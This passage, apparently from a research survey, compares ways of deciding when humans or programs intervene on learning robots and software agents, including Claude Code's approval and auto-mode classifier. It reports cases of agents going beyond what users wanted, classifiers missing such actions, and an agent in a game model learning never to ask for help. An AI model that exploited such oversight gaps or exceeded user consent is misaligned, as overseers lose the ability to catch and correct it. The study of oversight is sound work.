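Tong's game has no lasting states, which is its most important omission. A toppled stack doesn't block the aisle in the next round, and a shutdown lasts only one round. In a real warehouse, the accident that teaches the operator about the hazard may injure someone. The Oversight Game includes lasting states and permanent shutdown, but its players have no private information. Garber and colleagues study only a single decision. Tong lists combining lasting states with private information as the main open problem.

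A persistent hazard also makes learning easier than it would be in practice. If each shelf has its own bracket, an accident at one is much weaker evidence about the next.

Tong's robot always knows whether there is a hazard, but real sensors raise false alarms. The rarer the hazard, the more accurate the sensors must be for a request to remain a useful warning. If 30% of retrievals involve a hazard, the operator should stop the robot when it asks, even if it also asks in 80% of safe retrievals. If 1% involve a hazard, the operator should stop it only if it asks in fewer than roughly 2% of safe retrievals.

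Neither Garber's nor Tong's work included human participants, and what is known about real supervisors suggests that they would struggle with hidden hazards. The participants in *Q-OIL* tended to step in when progress stalled, but a robot reaching quickly for an item on a weak shelf appears to be making good progress. Korkmaz and Bıyık model supervisors who act on their prediction of the robot's next move, but an operator could predict the grasp perfectly and still not know about the bracket. Tong models two extremes, an operator who ignores what a request implies and one who draws exactly the right conclusion from it. Neither model accounts for an operator who has approved hundreds of harmless requests and may treat the next one as routine.

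## Who should decide when an intervention starts and ends

An operator who cannot see that a shelf bracket is failing depends on the robot to ask for help. But a robot that is confident in a wrong action will not ask, so the operator has to step in unprompted. Whoever is allowed to start an intervention therefore determines which failures get corrected, and so what the next policy learns. What it learns also depends on who may choose the replacement action, end the intervention and label the data.

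Besides the human-gated and agent-gated systems introduced earlier, engineers have built learned gates, in which a second program takes control and a person is only a backup.

| | Human-gated | Agent-gated | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the intervention | Operator | Policy or monitor | Second program |
| Who chooses the action | Operator | Operator | Second program |
| Who ends it | Operator | Monitor, or a fixed time limit | Second program |
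| Who labels the data | Training software | Training software, sometimes using the operator's ratings | Training software |

Wan and colleagues compared about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that judgements that are easier to obtain are generally less informative about the task. A person's judgement is usually the closest to what the task requires and the hardest to obtain.

### What constant watching achieves

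The best argument for letting a person decide when an intervention starts and ends is that a person can notice failures the policy cannot detect. When a robot mistakes the middle drawer for the top one, the policy's confidence may be as high as when it is right, but anyone watching can see the error.

In *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan had students supervise a car in the MetaDrive simulator. Policies trained with PVP and RLIF, human-gated methods in which the person decides when to intervene, completed 17% and 19% of test drives. Three earlier agent-gated methods, in which the agent decides, completed between 0% and 6%, although one of them involved a person in 87% of the training steps. The methods also differ in how they learn from the data, so who decides may not be the only cause of the gap.

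Under PVP and RLIF, the students had to pay attention to all 20,000 training steps. They rated the concentration required at 4.5 and 4.7 out of 5. One person can't watch a whole fleet that closely, and people who try will miss things.

### Asking for help within a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot ask for help when its situation is either new or risky. To measure novelty, they train several copies of the policy on different samples of the human data and calculate how much the copies' actions vary. They define risk as

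Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q is the estimated probability that the robot will reach its goal, discounted for the time it takes. A robot that has wedged a ring against the side of a peg may be in a familiar position and still be likely to fail, so it needs both measures.

The engineer sets a budget, such as 1% of steps. The software sets the two thresholds so that about 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed each threshold. The robot takes control back when its proposed action is close to the human's and its risk is below the median. Because this rule is stricter than the rule for asking the human for help, control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

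On a simulated task of threading a ring onto a peg, the final policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Removing either novelty or risk reduced the 73 successes to 49.

However, the budget limits only how often interventions start. In successful training episodes, people controlled an average of 43.6 steps with ThriftyDAgger and 20.3 with HG-DAgger, or about 42% and 17% of all steps. ThriftyDAgger's policy therefore had more human data to copy, which may explain part of its advantage. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around pegs, the two methods used similar amounts of human control. ThriftyDAgger then succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, too small a difference to show which gate is better.

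Hoque and colleagues measure the supervisor's burden as

B = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of interventions, I is the number of human actions in each, and L is the time lost in switching control. With the averages from the ring task, this gives 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger is therefore less of a burden only if each switch costs more than about 38 steps. But the formula leaves out watching. An HG-DAgger operator also has to watch about 97 robot steps per episode, which brings the total to 117 steps of attention, compared with 44 for ThriftyDAgger.

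The difference was clearer when ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, even though the supervisor was also playing a memory game, and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, when the supervisor had nothing else to do. With SafeDAgger, an older agent-gated method, the robots completed only 3.0 tasks per session and signaled for help 22 times, compared with 8 times for ThriftyDAgger.

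### Errors the policy is sure about

Several copies of a policy can agree on the wrong action, particularly if the same situation is missing from all their training data. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows this in MetaDrive. When the car ahead suddenly turned right, the expert would have intervened, but the copies agreed closely enough that the policy did not ask for help. The policy also asked for help on a bend it could handle.

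Their method, AIM, estimates whether the expert would object to the policy's action. It trains a function Q(s, a) to be −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for the policy's actions when the two differ by more than a tolerance, by minimising

(Q(s, aᴴ) + 1)² + f · (Q(s, aᴿ) − 1)².

Here aᴴ is the expert's action, aᴿ is the policy's, and f is 1 if they differ by more than the tolerance and 0 otherwise. This term is like PVP's loss with the signs reversed. A second term spreads the values to earlier steps, so the car can request an intervention before it gets into trouble.

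The expert decides when to intervene in the first two drives. After that, the car signals for help when Q is above a threshold that only 5% of its earlier states would exceed. As the policy comes to act more like the expert, Q falls and the car signals less often.

Cai and colleagues limited every method to 2,000 steps of expert involvement, including time spent watching. AIM's policy completed 82% of test drives, close to the expert's 84%, while HG-DAgger's completed 61% and ThriftyDAgger's 58%.

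Comparing AIM with ThriftyDAgger is fairer than comparing it with HG-DAgger, because AIM and ThriftyDAgger each collected about 2,000 expert actions. HG-DAgger collected only about 900, since watching used up the rest of its allowance. How AIM compares with HG-DAgger's human gating therefore depends on whether a step of watching should count as much as a step of driving.

The expert in these tests was a program that never got tired, and Cai and colleagues assumed it was always right. AIM also learns its estimates from situations in which the expert has already acted, so it could still miss a danger unlike any of those. It therefore reduces the problem of confident errors but does not remove it.

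### Letting people rate the requests

Xue and colleagues' method, AGSA, lets the person influence when the system asks for help. A separate gating agent makes the request, and the person drives for a fixed number of steps. Afterward, they rate whether the request was justified and whether they drove better than during the previous intervention. The gating agent learns from these ratings to compare the long-term value of calling a person with that of leaving the policy in control.

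The policy learns from the same penalty of −1 as in RLIF. It never trains on the person's driving, so clumsy steering does not directly harm it. But it receives the penalty only when the gating agent requests help, so it is not penalized for dangers that the gating agent does not detect.

In the test with students, AGSA involved people in 7,900 of the 20,000 steps. Its policy completed 40% of test drives, about twice as many as RLIF's or PVP's. During training, AGSA had a total of 51 collisions and departures from the road, compared with 63 for RLIF and 64 for PVP.

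After training, AGSA's policy had a safety cost of 5.8 per drive, compared with 3.9 for RLIF's. It also earned 55% more reward per drive, probably because it drove further, so its safety cost per unit of reward was about the same. The random control delays and speed changes added to imitate remote operation may have been harder for students who had to spot each danger themselves.

When interventions have a fixed length, neither the person nor the policy decides when they end. When Xue and colleagues extended each intervention from 4 steps to 10 in a simulated hopping task, the average score fell from 94 to 31. They suggest that long interventions make the training data less like what the policy encounters on its own, and that a poor supervisor may make a mistake that ends the attempt early.

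### Programs that step in themselves

A learned gate can check every action without getting tired. In *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023), a task agent tries to earn as much reward as possible, while a safety agent sees each proposed action before it runs and can replace it. The safety agent's reward at each step is

−L − c·m,

where L is the size of any safety violation, m is 1 if the safety agent overrides the task agent and 0 otherwise, and c is a fixed cost. It should therefore step in only when doing so is expected to reduce future violations by more than c. If an action has a 0.5 probability of causing a violation of size 50 and c is 0.1, overriding it saves 25 for a cost of 0.1.

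Mguni and colleagues tested DESTA in Lunar Lander, counting drifting too far to either side as a violation. DESTA had the lowest safety costs and the highest scores of the methods they compared. In a route-finding task, they added a safety agent to a policy that had learned only to reach the goal, and the combined system reached it safely.

No people took part in these tests, and someone had to define the violations in advance. The task agent's reward also does not include safety. When the safety agent replaces a dangerous action, the task agent receives the reward for the safe one, so training gives it little incentive to stop proposing dangerous ones. The system would therefore need to keep the safety agent after training.

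Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, use a learned gate to take over routine corrections on a real robot arm. Their program estimates the value V of the robot's situation, which rises from 0 at the start of a task to 1 when it is complete. It then measures how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate ε:

Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) · Σ γᵢ (ε − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ).

The sum runs over the last few steps, ΔV is the change in value at each step, and the weights γᵢ are smaller for older steps. If the value has stayed at 0.3 for five steps, ε is 0.02, and each step is weighted 0.9 times as much as the one after it, then R is about 0.057. If the value had stayed at 0.9 instead, R would be about 0.008. The formula resembles the progress rule that best predicted people's takeovers in *Q-OIL*.

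If R gets high enough, the program looks up a similar failure from an earlier attempt and steers the robot toward a good state the robot reached later in that attempt. Across five tasks, policies trained this way succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL alone. The share of training steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. With 20 test attempts per task, the difference in success could partly be luck, but the reduction in human control is large. As Deng and colleagues acknowledge, the program may step in too late if its value estimates are wrong. For example, it would not step in if the estimates wrongly showed that the robot was making progress.

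UniIntervene's gate stays fixed while the robot learns, but *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains the gate and the policy together. The gate chooses among the policy, a program that steers the robot back to a successful demonstration, and a scripted plan based on where the objects are. Its reward is the task reward minus small penalties for using help and for taking time. The system also runs the policy without help at regular intervals, and lengthens these periods as the policy improves, because the gate could otherwise keep using help that the policy no longer needs.

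Average success over five tasks was 90%, compared with 84% for both HIL-SERL and UniIntervene. People controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL and 19% for UniIntervene, but human and automated interventions together covered 56% of the steps. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate without help rose from 0% to 88%.

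The 0.77% counts only the steps that people controlled, not those they watched. Lin and colleagues report that people took over mainly in early training, when the policy could enter unsafe states, so someone had to be watching at least then. People also had to write the scripted plans, and without those plans the success rate fell to zero on both tasks tested. Learning when to use each controller mattered less on these tasks, since replacing the learned choice among the three controllers with a random one lowered the success rate from 88% to 75% on one task and from 85% to 80% on the other.

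Human effort is also hard to compare between studies. On a whiteboard-wiping task, people controlled 31% of HIL-SERL's training steps in Deng and colleagues' tests and 63% in Lin and colleagues' tests, although both used the same model of arm. Both studies measured success and human control but not safety violations, so they do not show whether a learned gate prevents accidents as well as a person does.

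### Letting the supervisor override without being asked

In the earlier one-step example of the Oversight Game, the players could get stuck with the agent never asking and the supervisor never overseeing, because the supervisor could correct only an agent that asked. Suppose the supervisor can now override the agent unasked, while the penalty of 50, its probability of 0.5 and the two costs of 0.1 stay the same. This variant is not in Overman and Bayati's work, but the payoffs follow from their reward:

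| | Supervisor trusts | Supervisor oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −25 | −0.1 |
| Agent asks | −25.1 | −0.2 |

The unsafe equilibrium disappears because, if the agent plays, the supervisor can raise the reward from −25 to −0.1 by overseeing, without waiting for the agent to change. The only equilibrium is for the agent to play and the supervisor to oversee, which is slightly better than the best outcome under the old rule.

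But the agent now learns never to ask for help, because asking always reduces its reward by 0.1 and changes nothing. Safety therefore depends entirely on the supervisor, and the expected reward drops back to −25 whenever the supervisor isn't watching. The agent also doesn't learn which situations call for help, as it could under the old rule, so it has no such knowledge to use with a new supervisor.

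Constant watching is also expensive when danger is rare. Suppose only one decision in 1,000 carries this risk. Overseeing all of them costs 100, while never overseeing costs an expected 25, so the supervisor does better by not watching at all. Now suppose that, unlike in the Oversight Game, the supervisor sees a request before choosing. An agent that recognises the danger and asks only then brings the total cost down to 0.2. If it recognises such dangers only 90% of the time, the expected cost is

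0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 2.68,

which is still far less than 100.

If 100 of the 1,000 decisions were dangerous, the same agent would incur a total penalty of 268, compared with 100 for a supervisor who watched everything and missed nothing. If that supervisor missed 10% of the dangers, the penalty would rise to 350, and relying on the agent's requests would again be better. The best arrangement therefore depends on how common the dangers are and on whether the person or the agent is more likely to miss them. An arrangement can also let the supervisor override and the agent ask for help, which is useful when each would miss different dangers.

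### Approval and interruption in software agents

Software agents give users similar choices. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands. Under manual approval, it needs the user's permission before it acts. The user can instead let it work and interrupt it when something looks wrong, or delegate approval to another program.

Users tend to give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. According to a Blockchain News report on a study Anthropic published in early 2026, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may still have been supervising the agent, but by interrupting it instead of approving its actions. But people who use a tool for 750 sessions may have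 differed from other users from the start.

The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that manual approval was still the default at the time. Some of the change could therefore come from users adjusting the settings to match their existing preferences.

Interruption works best when the user can undo the damage. If an agent has already deleted the only copy of a database, interrupting it is too late, but an approval step could have prevented the deletion. Latent Space, summarising the same study, reports that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared to be irreversible. In principle, a system could require approval for irreversible actions and rely on interruption for the rest.

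Approval protects users only if they read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to take individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most of the individual actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers received a clearly dangerous command in place of one request partway through a programming session. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

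These testers trusted an agent that asked, which is the worst of the four outcomes in the one-step game. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users.

Since August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have by default delegated approval to a classifier, called auto mode, that reviews risky actions before they run. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including all but 6 of the 143 that the testers had rejected. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

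Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, so the experiment is the better evidence.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a less favourable result from an earlier test, in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be worse than careful manual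 review and does not recommend replacing such review with it on high-stakes infrastructure.

The classifier does not receive Claude's explanations, so they cannot influence whether it approves an action. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually chooses the replacement. Anthropic instructs Claude to look for a safer approach, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user again decides whether to approve actions.

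### Who decides what an override teaches

The person who overrides a policy rarely decides how that override is used in training. UniIntervene++ puts every step taken by a human or an automated helper in the same store as the expert demonstrations, regardless of what the operator thought of it. As in HIL-SERL, the task reward may later show that a correction was poor, but the operator already knew that at the time. ThriftyDAgger only imitates, so it has no task reward to reveal poor corrections.

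AGSA gives the operator more control by having them rate whether each intervention was necessary and whether it went well. These ratings affect only the timing of the gating agent's future requests. The policy still receives its −1 even if the operator rates the request as a mistake, although the rating should make similar requests less common.

Anthropic's comparison of approval modes used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. Such a setting lets software users decide whether the company can use their data, but not how it should interpret a rejection. A programmer might reject a command because it is dangerous, because they want to run it themselves, or because they have changed their mind. If the log contains only the rejection, whoever writes the training software has to guess the reason.

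Overrides can also supply the cases for testing the gate. Anthropic took its 52 test cases from actions that employees had rejected or that someone had flagged afterward. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed could not appear in the set, so the test may underestimate how often the classifier misses dangers that people also overlook.

Operators could settle much of this themselves by recording a reason with each override and marking any correction they handled badly. The few seconds this takes each time would be manageable in a system that rarely asks for help, but would add to the burden on someone who already has to watch every step.
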